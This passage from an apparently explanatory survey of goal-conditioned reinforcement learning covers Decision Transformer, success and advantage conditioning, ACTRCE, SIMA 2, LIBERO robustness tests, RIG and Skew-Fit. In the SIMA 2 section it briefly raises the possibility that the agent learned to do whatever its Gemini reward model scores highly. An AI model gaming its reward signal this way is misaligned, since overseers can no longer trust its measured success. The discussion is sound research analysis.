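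In a deterministic environment this always holds, because the actions alone determine the outcome. Paster and colleagues point out that the standard offline benchmarks are deterministic or nearly so, which hid the problem.

### What it takes to find the best policy

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give three conditions under which asking for a score f(s₁) comes close to producing it. The recordings must contain that score with probability at least α from every starting state. Each action must have its usual result except with probability ε. Finally, the target must fall by exactly the reward received, as Decision Transformer's does. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and episodes last H steps, the average shortfall is at most

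ε (1/α + 2) H².

With H = 10, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, the limit is 0.12 points out of a possible 10. With ε = 0.01, it is 12 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the possible 10. The policy is optimal if ε is 0, the user asks for the best achievable score and the recordings contain that score.

That proviso is harder to meet than it sounds. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, only the recorded behaviour is random. The agent first chooses between two rooms, then earns 1 point for each step it stays in the good room or half a point for each step in the poor one, until it leaves. The recorded agent stayed with probability 0.1 per step in the good room and 0.5 in the poor one. Earning 3 points takes three stays in the good room, with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, or six in the poor room, with probability 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016. A policy given a target of 3 points therefore favours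 the poor room. If an episode lasts at most H steps, only a target above H/2, which is impossible to reach in the poor room, clearly favours the good one. For H = 20, fewer than one recorded episode in ten billion has such a score. A method that learns values step by step needs only a few examples of staying in the good room.

### Joining parts of separate trajectories

Return conditioning is also weak at trajectory stitching, which means combining the good parts of different recordings. Suppose some recordings start at A, pass through B and end in a dead end with a return of 0. Others start at C, pass through B and reach the exit for a return of 1. An agent starting at A should go to B and then to the exit. Q-learning finds this route, as it did in the three-bit example, because the second set of recordings gives B a high value and the first set shows that A leads to B. Return conditioning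 relies on whole episodes, and no recorded episode from A earned a return of 1.

A neural network might still generalise to the missing case, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a point moving around a wall. On an easier dataset, a small network that saw only the present state did nearly as well as value-based methods. Imitating the first set of recordings led it to places from which recordings in the second set reached the goal. Decision Transformer failed completely, because it also saw where the agent had come from, and every recording that began that way had missed the goal. When the researchers added recordings that led away from the start in another direction, the small network failed as well.

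Value-based methods also did better on most of the benchmark datasets that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried, especially in the ant mazes, where an agent has to stitch together pieces of wandering routes. Decision Transformer did better on a small but mostly good dataset of 25 human demonstrations of turning a pen with a robot hand. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still lists stitching as "the central limitation" of Decision Transformers.

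### Asking for an average, or for an improvement

One way to address the problem of luck is to change the label. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, sorts trajectories into groups and labels each trajectory with its group's average return. If the groups in the gambling example are "safe" and "gamble", their labels are 1 and −5, and asking for 1 selects the safe action.

The groups must reflect what the agent did, not how lucky it was. ESPER trains one network to assign the groups and another to predict the next state, with the group as one of its inputs. Training pushes the first network toward groups that help predict the agent's actions and away from groups that help predict the next state. In the 2048 puzzle, where a score of 1 means always winning, ESPER reached 0.81, CQL 0.70 and Decision Transformer 0.57. However, the method needs a good model of the environment, this kind of adversarial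 training can be unstable, and it doesn't help with stitching.

Another option is to condition on the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

When half the recorded choices are gambles, V is −2, so the advantage is +3 for the safe action and −3 for the gamble. A policy conditioned on a positive advantage therefore chooses the safe action. Kumar and colleagues had already tried conditioning on the advantage in 2019 and found it more effective than conditioning on the return. But their version used the observed return in place of Q, so a winning gamble would get an advantage of 5 − (−2) = 7, higher than the safe action's 3. The advantage removes the effect of luck only if Q is an average over good and bad luck, and return conditioning was meant to avoid estimating such averages.

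### Imitating success as a cautious improvement

If return conditioning does not generally find the best policy, it may still find a better one. In January 2026, Russo, in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), analysed the case where each episode either succeeds or fails and the new policy imitates the actions from successful episodes. Developers of language models do this when they train a model on those of its own answers that turned out correct. The new policy is

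π₊(a|s) = π₀(a|s) · Q(s,a) / V(s),

where π₀ is the old policy and Q and V are its probabilities of success.

Russo proves that π₊ is the exact solution of an optimisation problem. Among all policies within a certain distance of π₀, it has the greatest first-order improvement, meaning the gain estimated on the states that π₀ visits. The distance is the χ² divergence,

χ²(π₊‖π₀) = Σₐ π₀(a|s) (π₊(a|s)/π₀(a|s) − 1)²,

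which heavily penalises moving probability to actions that were rare before. The data determine how far the policy may move. At every state, three quantities are equal:

[ Σₐ π₊(a|s)Q(s,a) − V(s) ] / V(s) = χ²(π₊‖π₀) = (standard deviation of Q / mean of Q)².

The first is the relative gain from using the new policy to choose one action, the second is how much the policy changed, and the third is how much the choice of action affects the chance of success. None of them can be negative, so exact success conditioning never makes a policy worse.

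The theorem requires "success" to reflect the true objective, so the gambling example doesn't contradict it. Russo describes a way to meet this requirement by rescaling returns to run from 0 to 1, then marking each episode a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the gambling example, −15 becomes 0, 5 becomes 1 and the safe payment of 1 becomes 0.8. The safe action then succeeds 80% of the time and the gamble 50%. Starting from equal use of both, the new policy plays safe with probability 0.8/1.3, or about 62%, and its average return rises from −2 to about −1.3. If success instead means scoring at least 5, only gambles succeed, so the new policy always gambles and its average return falls to −5.

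The faithful version is slow, and it typically fails by changing the policy too little. If one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, success conditioning from an even mix raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which closes 1% of the gap to the best policy. Repeating the process with fresh data can help. In the gambling example, ten exact rounds would raise the probability of choosing the safe action to about 99%. A high threshold can also speed up learning when the best action reliably exceeds it, but a threshold that is too high favours volatile actions with low average returns. Russo's equalities describe the ideal policy π₊, which a network trained on limited data only approximates.

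### A robot asked for better-than-usual actions

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used advantage conditioning to train a large robot policy at the company Physical Intelligence. Like other policies for robots that follow instructions, it receives camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction. It also receives one of two short texts, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". During training, the text indicates whether the recorded action turned out better than expected. When the robot is working, the text is normally "Advantage: positive", to prompt better-than-expected actions.

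A separate network of 670 million parameters makes that judgement. People mark each episode as a success or a failure, and the network learns to predict, from the images and the instruction, how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. For a recorded action, the advantage is

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ),

where oₜ₊ₙ is the observation N steps later. If folding a shirt should take another 400 steps, and 50 steps later the estimate is 300, the robot is 50 steps ahead of expectation. The label is positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold set for each task. Luck can still affect the N observed steps, but V averages over what comes later.

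The robot first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then practises a particular task. People sometimes take over to correct it, and the program labels all their corrections positive. After each round of practice, the researchers retrain both networks on all the data for that task. On folding varied laundry and making espresso, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

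These gains combine the effects of new data, human corrections and advantage conditioning. Two other experiments partly separate these effects. On folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of practice without corrections raised successes per hour by 50%. Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same data with PPO and with a method that imitates higher-advantage actions more strongly. Both performed far worse than advantage conditioning, although PPO was at a disadvantage because it is designed for fresh data and had to learn from old data here. In a stricter test, where the shirt's collar had to face up, the success rate reached 97% after two rounds. The robot still depended on people to judge its attempts and reset the scene.

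### Return conditioning in 2026

Researchers continue to build on Decision Transformer. For example, *Decision Titan* (2026) addresses long-term memory for offline agents. The goal can also be several numbers, such as one return per objective, as in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Choosing the target remains awkward. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* that users generally set it above the highest possible return, yet a target that is too high or too low makes the policy worse. They also question whether a single number needs its own token at every step. Their version mixes the return-to-go into the state's encoding or into the transformer's output, which shortens the sequence by a third. On recordings that mix medium and expert running by a simulated cheetah, it scored 94.2, compared with 86.8 for Decision Transformer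 and 91.6 for CQL. On similar recordings for two other simulated bodies, it beat Decision Transformer by less than four points.

Many other variants restore the value function that the original left out. Some use Q-learning to correct the return labels, which helps with stitching, and others use a critic to choose among actions. Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Guided Decision Transformer*, found that a critic is not enough in long episodes, because the policy's own past actions fill its context and eventually that history no longer resembles any recording. Their policy proposes one action for each of several history lengths. The program discards proposals from lengths at which the network has recently predicted the next state badly, and the critic chooses among the rest. In a medium-sized point maze, this made the longest run of bad predictions about an eighth as long as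 when the critic chose among all the proposals.

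## Written instructions as goals: from ACTRCE to SIMA 2

A target score specifies how much an agent should achieve but not what it should do. The robots of π∗0.6 received their task as a written instruction. Sentences are the most natural goals for people to give, but a program can't easily check whether a state of the world satisfies one. *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) offered an early solution by extending hindsight relabelling to language. When an episode fails, a "teacher" describes in a sentence what the agent did achieve, and the agent learns from the episode as if that sentence had been its instruction.

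ACTRCE expresses goals in language because the map φ from states to goals is hard to define for some goals. For a box on a table, φ keeps three coordinates. For a goal such as avoiding collisions while driving, countless camera images satisfy the goal and no subset of the pixels expresses it, but the words "avoid collisions" do.

### One failed episode, three instructions

The main tests took place in ViZDoom, an environment based on the shooting game Doom. The agent has a first-person view of a room with several objects and can turn left, turn right or move forward. The episode ends when the agent touches any object or after 30 steps. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the object it touches fits the instruction and 0 otherwise.

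In Chan and colleagues' example, the instruction is "Go to the armor", but the agent walks to a blue torch. Suppose the room also contains a red pillar. The program can then store the episode under three instructions:

| Instruction | Where it comes from | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the armor | the original command | 0 |
| Go to the blue torch | advice about what the agent achieved | 1 |
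| Go to the red pillar | advice about what it did not achieve | 0 |

The images and actions are identical in all three copies, so the network can account for the difference in reward only by using the sentence.

The teacher was a program that looked up the object the agent had touched in the game's internal data and picked a fitting sentence from the training instructions. Several sentences usually fit, since a blue torch is also a torch, a blue object and perhaps the largest object in the room. If the agent touched nothing, the program gave no positive advice. Chan and colleagues tried "Reach no object" for such episodes, but adding that sentence didn't improve performance.

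A recurrent network reads the instruction word by word and produces 64 numbers between 0 and 1. Another network turns the image into 64 feature maps, each recording where some visual pattern occurs, and the program multiplies each map by one of the numbers. An instruction about something blue can therefore strengthen the maps that respond to blue relative to the others.

### How much advice, and how far it generalises

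Chan and colleagues trained the agent on 56 instructions and held back 15 for testing. In a room with seven objects, a deep Q-network without advice followed 8% of the training instructions. With advice, it followed 80% of them and 76% of the instructions it had never seen. An agent that ignored the sentence and walked to a random object would succeed about 14% of the time, so the advised network was using its instructions. Advice helped less with five objects, where success by luck was more common. The network reached 73% without advice and 83% with it.

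A human teacher could not comment on millions of frames, so the researchers also tried stopping the advice early. When the advice covered only the first 1% of training, the agent's success rate was still 73% on the training instructions and 66% on the new ones.

They also tested whether the agent benefited from language itself or only from having a label for each goal. One version replaced every sentence with an arbitrary code. Both versions reached 80% on single instructions. On pairs joined by "and", such as going to a torch and then to a pillar, the code version reached 24% and the language version reached 97%. The language version also completed 83% of new pairs, which the code version could not attempt because it had never learned their codes. Kaelbling's table has the same weakness, and building instructions from shared words is one way to avoid it.

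A third version used InferLite, a sentence encoder already trained on general text. This let the agent handle words that never occurred in its own training, such as "lantern" for "torch" or "crimson" for "red". With one word swapped for a synonym like these, the agent succeeded 66% of the time on the training instructions and 62% on the held-out ones. Each of these figures comes from only two training runs.

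The other environment was a nine-by-nine grid with coloured goal tiles and lava. Here the teacher also described failures, for instance with "Reach red lava". With six lava tiles, agents that received these descriptions succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 63% for agents that heard only about desirable achievements. Learning to reach lava on command evidently helped the agents learn to reach other goals.

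### What a sentence adds and what it takes away

Written instructions can express goals that a list of target coordinates can't express in general. "Go to the torch" covers every position and angle from which the agent might touch a torch. Whether a pillar satisfies "Go to the largest object" depends on what else is in the room. "Avoid any lava" is a prohibition. Words can also combine into goals that nobody listed in advance.

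The drawback is that no simple φ exists. As in CraftaxGC, one state satisfies many goals, but the designer can no longer list them all. The designer also has no distance on which to set a tolerance. "Go to the blue torch" and "Go to the blue pillar" differ by one word, though the two objects may be at opposite ends of the room. A sentence encoder can measure how similar two instructions are in meaning, but not how many steps the agent is from success.

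Something else therefore has to judge success. Liu and colleagues describe a compromise in which the goals are combinations of a few fixed predicates, such as "close" and "above", so that a simple function can translate them into vectors. For free text, the judge is usually a person or a learned model. Chan and colleagues point out that relabelling requires more than judging success. An earlier system, AGILE, had learned to decide whether a state satisfies a given instruction, which is enough to supply rewards. To act as the teacher in Chan and colleagues' method, a model would also have to write a sentence that fits a given state. Modern vision-language models, such as the one in Xu and colleagues' robot system, can do both.

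### SIMA 2: instructions for a video-game player

The same kind of model can also serve as the policy. A vision-language-action model is a network, usually pretrained on text and images, that takes camera images and an instruction as input and outputs actions. It is a goal-conditioned policy π(a|o,g) in which the goal g is a sentence.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) presents such a model from Google DeepMind for playing 3D video games. The team includes Harris Chan, first author on ACTRCE. The agent is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller language models, further trained on gameplay. Its prompt contains the current instruction, recent video frames and earlier text. It outputs text that a program converts into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements, and it can also write out its reasoning or reply to the user. It has no access to the game's internal state. In NYU's *Google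 DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, the games researcher Julian Togelius calls playing in real time from images alone "hard mode".

Unlike ACTRCE, SIMA 2 has no separate network for the goal. Words, images and actions form a single sequence of tokens, so the agent can apply Gemini's existing knowledge of language. When a user asked it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it wrote that this meant the red house down the street, then went there. It also followed instructions in French, German and Chinese, although all its gameplay data was in English, and it could act on emojis or a sketch of a tree. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, had learned language only from descriptions of gameplay, which limited it to the words they contained. SIMA 1 had learned over 600 short skills, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map, according to Google DeepMind's announcement,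 *SIMA 2* (2025).

### How SIMA 2 learned to follow instructions

Most of the training data consists of recordings of people playing. In some, one person played freely and afterwards described what they had done. These descriptions are much like the advice in ACTRCE, but SIMA Team acknowledge that they may not match what the player was trying to do. In others, one person gave live instructions and another carried them out, so the words influenced the actions.

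People rarely explain themselves while playing, so for SIMA 2 a larger Gemini model added reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good examples. Training on these taught the agent to connect what it writes with what it does.

The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks made of a starting state, an instruction and a function that checks for success. The instruction and function correspond to Colas and colleagues' pair of an encoding and an achievement function, and the starting state is an addition. Participants looked around in a game and suggested things to do from that point, and the team removed tasks that people could not finish within the time limit.

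### Success rates in familiar and unfamiliar games

The team judged the trained agent's success in several ways. In research environments, a program could look up whether the agent had lifted the cube. Commercial games don't usually expose such information, so the team wrote programs that looked for on-screen text indicating success. The text had to stay visible for several seconds, and in some tasks the agent also had to stop acting once it had finished. When a program couldn't assess success, five people watched each video and judged it.

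SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks in the games it had trained on, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people. The people had experience with the games, but some tasks allowed only a few seconds, and SIMA Team found that players did better without time limits. SIMA 2 came closest to people at interacting with things and handling objects, and was weaker at gathering resources and fighting.

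Understanding an instruction is only a small part of carrying it out. Without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the tasks that a program could check, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. But the training lowered SIMA 2's scores on tests of programming, mathematics and science by between 8% and 20% compared with the original model.

The team also tested the agent on tasks from two games it had never played, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft. Its success rate in each was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's. In Minecraft it completed tasks of 26 out of 50 types, compared with two for SIMA 1. People new to these games succeeded at their first attempt on about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. The team warns against comparing these rates directly with the agent's, because people failed mostly by running out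 of time, while the agent failed mostly by searching in the wrong places.

The team also tested SIMA 2 in photorealistic worlds that another model, Genie 3, generated as the agent moved through them. SIMA 2 could find its way to places that a user named, but the team gives only examples of this and no success rate.

### Letting Gemini set the tasks and mark the attempts

When SIMA 2 practices in a new game, two other Gemini models set its tasks and score its attempts. The task setter writes an instruction that should be achievable from the agent's current situation. After the attempt, the reward model scores the video from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and how directly it did so. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of videos. The agent trains on its own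 scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

To isolate the effect of practice, the team first used a fixed list of ASKA tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. At the start, SIMA 2 passed the threshold on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it passed on all of them and scored higher on average than people with hours of experience in the game.

The model that produced these scores also supplied the training signal, so the agent may partly have learned to do whatever that model rates highly. A second experiment provides a check that doesn't depend on that model. In it, the task setter chose the tasks and concentrated on skills that were still weak, such as using the crafting menu. Afterwards, a person guided the agent through the game's sequence of buildings and tools. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

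The agent practised in cities generated by Genie 3, where its scores often rose by 25 points or more. It also improved on most test tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. The Gemini reward model again produced these scores.

Whether the agent sets its own goals depends on what counts as the agent. The policy receives each goal as a sentence from outside, just as it does from a human user. If the agent includes all three Gemini models, it generates its own goals, though people still wrote the prompts that steer the task setter toward useful skills.

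SIMA 2 still has a short memory, imprecise control and difficulty with tasks that take many steps. In early November 2026, Google DeepMind's website still listed it as the company's agent of this kind. In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced a newer version of the world generator, with more advanced physics and more natural human movement.

### Does the policy use the instruction?

A policy can succeed at a task without using the instruction if the scene shows which task it is. This is a concern for LIBERO, the set of simulated robot-arm tasks on which researchers usually compare robot policies. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) write the policy as π(a|o,l), where l is the instruction, and success as a test G(s,l) on the state. They point out that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and success tests as its training tasks, with only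 slight differences in starting position.

If each training scene comes with only one instruction, the instruction adds no information beyond the scene. A policy π(a|o) conditioned only on the scene can then imitate the demonstrations as well as one also conditioned on the instruction. Kumar and colleagues had found the same problem with target returns.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. Rewording the instructions lowered success by 25 percentage points on average, the second smallest drop of the seven. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, one of the best models, fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%. Moving the camera lowered the success rate of π₀, an earlier relative of π∗0.6, from 94.2% to 15.8%.

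The small effect of wording could mean that the models handle rewording well or that they hardly use the instruction. Fei and colleagues ran two further tests to find out. First, they left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well as before on LIBERO's object-fetching tasks but much worse on tasks with several stages. Next, they kept the scene but asked for a different object, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robots tended to fetch the original object. The second test is more telling, because a policy that followed its instructions would have fetched the new object.

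Zhou and colleagues report similar behaviour. A robot asked to put salad dressing in a basket did so just as readily when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd". When the researchers replaced the bottle with a tin of soup, it picked up the soup, and when they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper on empty air. It could put a bowl on a stove and turn on the stove, but it failed when one instruction asked for both. These are individual examples, but the wider results were similar. Models' success rates fell from above 90% on the standard tasks to near zero when the researchers moved the objects or changed the task. A newer model, π₀.₅, was a partial exception, succeeding 38% of the time on one group of tasks with moved objects, where π₀ and OpenVLA scored zero.

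### What a vague instruction reveals

These policies do seem to use language at least sometimes. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes a test that replaces every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". The table gives success rates in percent for π₀, alone and with Residual Affordance Steering, a method the paper proposes.

| Group of tasks | π₀ | π₀ with steering |
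|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 29.2 | 79.0 |
| Object | 43.4 | 96.2 |
| Goal | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| Long | 30.2 | 69.4 |
| Average | 26.3 | 62.5 |

In Fei and colleagues' tests, π₀ averaged 94.2% with proper instructions and scored lower without them, so the wording clearly affects what it does. Some of the drop may simply be due to unfamiliar phrasing.

The steering method makes the policy more robust to bad instructions, but that doesn't necessarily mean the policy follows instructions more closely. The instruction "do something" doesn't specify which object to fetch, so a 96% success rate is possible only because the scene reveals the task. Steering barely helped on the Goal tasks, which all start from the same scene and can be told apart only by the wording of the instruction.

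Fei and colleagues' own remedy was to fine-tune a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful trajectories with altered scenes and wording. Its average success across the seven kinds of change rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, with most of the gain coming from better handling of new camera positions. Success with reworded instructions rose from 81.0% to 85.8%, but this doesn't show that the robot would now fetch the tomato sauce if told to, because the rewording never changes the task.

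A more direct remedy would be to train on the same scene with different instructions that require different actions. ACTRCE does this whenever it stores one episode under several sentences with different rewards. The shortcut is also less likely to work in SIMA 2's training, because a clearing with a tree, a campfire and an animal could be paired with many instructions.

Researchers have begun to report results for reworded instructions separately from results for changed tasks, so that a policy that ignores language isn't mistaken for one that understands it. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) does this using the LIBERO-PRO protocol, with 200 attempts for each combination of task group and change.

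### Text goals as hints

In November 2026, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models*, used text goals in a setting where the policy is free to disregard them. The environment is Craftax-Classic, the simpler of the two survival games behind CraftaxGC. At each step, a vision-language model looks at the screen and writes a short list of goals with priorities. A sentence encoder turns the list into a vector y, and the policy chooses its action from

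π(a | o, y).

The policy learns with PPO from the game's own rewards. In Qi and colleagues' formulas, the reward doesn't depend on the goal, so nothing penalises the agent for cutting down a tree when the written goal is to get stone. As with the labels in GRILL, the goal has an encoding but no achievement function, so it is useful only if following it tends to earn reward.

The quality of the suggestions therefore matters a great deal. To improve them, Qi and colleagues built a dataset of two million comparisons covering 43 goals. They recorded agents following goals from planning programs that other language models had written. Each comparison pairs an agent's actual goal list at some moment with a less suitable one, often from earlier or later in the same game. For an agent with only a wooden pickaxe, for example, collecting stone is a timely goal, but collecting a diamond is premature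 because it requires an iron pickaxe.

Standard preference training increases the probability of the better list y₊ relative to the worse list y₋ by minimising

−log σ( β log [π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)] ).

Here π is the goal-writing model, π₀ is the same model before this training, x is the situation, and β sets the strength of the comparison. The model soon learned to tell the better list from the worse one in almost every pair, but the agent it guided improved only a little. Qi and colleagues suspect that many of the worse lists were too easy to spot. Their modified method gives more weight to difficult pairs and limits how far the model may drift at each word. The agent found diamonds earlier with this method than with the others they compared. Its success rate was the highest on 15 of the game's 22 achievements and the second highest on the other seven.

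## Camera images a robot chooses for itself: RIG and Skew-Fit

A second language model wrote the tasks that SIMA 2 practised. A robot can also practise without task descriptions, by choosing a camera image and trying to make the scene in front of it match. Later, a person can show it a photograph of a puck in some position or a door at some angle, and the robot should reproduce that position or angle. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) introduced an influential method of this kind, called RIG after the title.

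Image goals don't require a list of the objects in the scene. An image has the same number of pixels however many objects it shows, so one network can handle scenes with different numbers of objects. Nair and colleagues trained a simulated arm with two pucks on the table, then tested it with zero, one or two, and it performed as well as before.

A robot that chooses its own goal images needs a way to find images that could occur, because almost every arrangement of pixels is noise. It also needs a measure of how close it is to the goal, and comparing images pixel by pixel works badly. If a small puck doesn't overlap its place in the goal image, about the same number of pixels differ whether the puck is 5 cm or 30 cm away. RIG uses one learned model for both tasks.

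### A compressed space of images

The model is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. If training demanded only accurate rebuilding, the codes could lie far apart, and a point chosen between them might decode to nonsense. A variational autoencoder therefore turns each image into a small cloud of possible codes, and training pulls all the clouds toward a standard bell curve around zero. They then overlap and leave few gaps, so a random point usually decodes to a plausible image. Training maximises

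E[ log p(s|z) ] − β D( q(z|s) ‖ p(z) ),

where s is the image, z is a code drawn from its cloud q(z|s), and p(z) is the bell curve. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. D measures how far the cloud is from the bell curve, and β sets how much that counts.

RIG then works as follows:

1. Move the arm with a simple exploration policy, such as random actions, and record camera images.
2. Train the autoencoder on these images, and fit a bell curve to their codes.
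3. Draw a random code z_g from this curve as the commanded goal for one episode.
4. Run the policy π(a|z,z_g), where z is the code of the present image. After each action, give the reward r = −‖z′ − z_g‖, the negative distance between the new image's code and the goal.
5. Relabel recorded steps, half with new random codes and half with codes of images from later in the same episode.
6. Update the policy and the Q-function with an off-policy algorithm, and from time to time train the autoencoder further on the new images.

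Because the policy and the reward use only codes, the robot never has to generate its goal image. RIG can also relabel any recorded step with any point in the code space, whereas ordinary hindsight relabelling can use only goals that the agent achieved. In simulated pushing, training on an even mix of these two kinds of goals worked much better than training on either kind alone.

After about an hour of practice on a real robot arm, RIG learned to reach positions shown in images. Learning to push a puck took about 25,000 steps. In 15 test attempts, the puck ended 4.5 cm from its target on average, compared with 14.9 cm for a version of hindsight experience replay that used raw images.

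### Why common outcomes get the most practice

RIG draws its goals from a model of what the camera has already recorded. If a door is closed in nearly every image, nearly every goal shows it closed. The robot then practises leaving it closed, which produces more images of a closed door.

The original experiments may have hidden this problem. Nair and colleagues write that a random policy collected the first images. But *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by the same six researchers, says that RIG's images were a uniform sample of each environment's possible states. Such a sample gives the autoencoder images of the puck everywhere on the table before practice begins. For the new comparison, the researchers trained RIG's autoencoder during practice, without that sample. RIG's goals then mostly showed the puck at its starting position and always showed the door closed.

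A code can also represent a goal that is impossible in the current episode. According to *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019), RIG assumes that the robot can reach every recorded state at any time. This assumption fails if, for example, the goal shows a red puck but the table now holds a blue one. The paper's method instead generates goals that fit the current scene. Such goals can still be physically implausible, so *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) adds knowledge of physics to the autoencoder.

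### Giving rare images more weight

Skew-Fit changes how often each recorded image counts. The autoencoder estimates the probability q(s) of each image, and the program gives the image the weight

w(s) = q(s)^α, with α below 0.

Because the power is negative, improbable images get large weights. The program resamples the images in proportion to their weights and trains the autoencoder on the resulting sample. The robot then practises with goals drawn from that sample or from the retrained autoencoder. This practice produces new images, and the cycle repeats.

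Suppose 90% of the recorded images show a closed door and 10% an open one. With α = −1, each closed image gets a weight of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 and each open one a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. Multiplying each weight by its group's share of the images gives both groups a total of 1, so the new selection is half closed and half open. With α = −1/2, the setting Pong and colleagues used for doors, the totals are about 0.95 for closed and 0.32 for open, so closed images make up 75% of the selection.

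If the robot always reaches its goals and only the latest images count, the gentler setting gets close to an even split in a few rounds:

| Round | Closed, α = −1/2 | Open, α = −1/2 | Closed, α = −1 | Open, α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 37% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 53% | 47% | 50% | 50% |

Each round raises the ratio of closed to open images to the power 1 + α. At α = −2, the shares would swap to 10% and 90%, then back again, without ever settling. An α closer to zero is also safer when the estimates q(s) are poor, since a badly underestimated image would otherwise dominate the selection. No value of α can help if the door has never moved, because there is no image of an open door to weight. The policy's randomness has to produce the first opening.

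### Varied goals that the robot can reach

Pong and colleagues derive the method from a single objective, the mutual information between the goal G and the final state S:

I(S;G) = H(G) − H(G|S).

H is entropy, a measure of variety or uncertainty, so H(G) is high when the goals are varied. H(G|S) is the uncertainty about which goal the robot had, given its final state, and is zero if the robot always reaches its goal. Suppose the two goals are an open door and a closed door, and they are equally common, so H(G) is 1 bit. A robot that always succeeds then has an H(G) − H(G|S) of 1 − 0 = 1. A robot that always leaves the door closed gets 1 − 1 = 0, because its final state is the same for both goals. A robot that always succeeds but chooses the open door as its goal only 10% of the time gets 0.47. Skew-Fit increases H(G), and goal-conditioned reinforcement learning reduces H(G|S).

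Pong and colleagues point out that an agent that instead maximised the variety of states directly would only learn to keep visiting different places, and a user could not send it to a particular one.

Skew-Fit proves that the goals become uniform over all possible states if certain conditions hold. The state space must have a finite volume, and each round must use unlimited samples. The policy must have some chance of reaching every state, and the states it reaches must be at least as varied as its goals. Small changes in the goals must not cause jumps in what the policy and the autoencoder learn. The estimates q(s) don't have to be exact, but their logarithms must correlate positively with those of the true probabilities. A mild enough α then makes the selected goals more varied than the visited states in every round, until the goals are uniform.

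The proof assumes that outcomes are as varied as goals, which leaves out much of the difficulty. An arm that hasn't learned to pull the handle leaves the door closed even when half its goals show it open. The proof therefore covers choosing goals for a policy that can already reach them, whereas the experiments had to train the policy at the same time. With exact estimates, the proof holds for any α from −1 up to, but not including, 0. In an ant labyrinth, Pong and colleagues used −2.5, outside that range, and Skew-Fit was still the only method they tried that made significant progress.

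### Opening a door without being told to

In the simulated door task, an arm had to pull a door to the angle shown in a goal image. Over six training runs, Skew-Fit ended closer to the target angles than RIG and the other methods for choosing goals or rewarding novelty. In a separate test, the researchers trained autoencoders on door images collected by a random policy, most of which showed the door closed. They then measured how well the autoencoders modelled a balanced set of images. Skew-Fit's weighting closed about four fifths of the gap between training on the unbalanced images and training on balanced ones.

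The Skew-Fit paper also compared the two methods on a real arm, training one agent with each and using no goals or rewards from people. After every seven and a half minutes of practice, the researchers tested the agent on five goal images and judged by eye whether the door ended at the right angle. The Skew-Fit agent opened the door occasionally after three hours and was nearly perfect after five and a half, with a final success rate of 95%. The RIG agent only began to open the door after five hours. A test with one robot and one door is weak evidence of how much faster Skew-Fit is in general, but it shows that a robot can learn to open a door this way in under six hours.

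The agent chose the goal for each episode and learned the codes it used to represent goals and measure success. In the door tasks, the program picked goals from recorded images in proportion to their weights. In simulated pushing, the goals were new codes drawn from the autoencoder.

The designers fixed everything else. They decided that a goal is an image, that success means a small distance between codes, and that rare images should count for more. They also chose α and the length of the code (16 numbers for the door task). They pointed a camera at the door and confined the real arm to a 10 cm cube of space around it, where random movements had a fair chance of moving the door. With the whole room to explore, the robot would have had many other unusual images to pursue.

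### When similar images mean different outcomes

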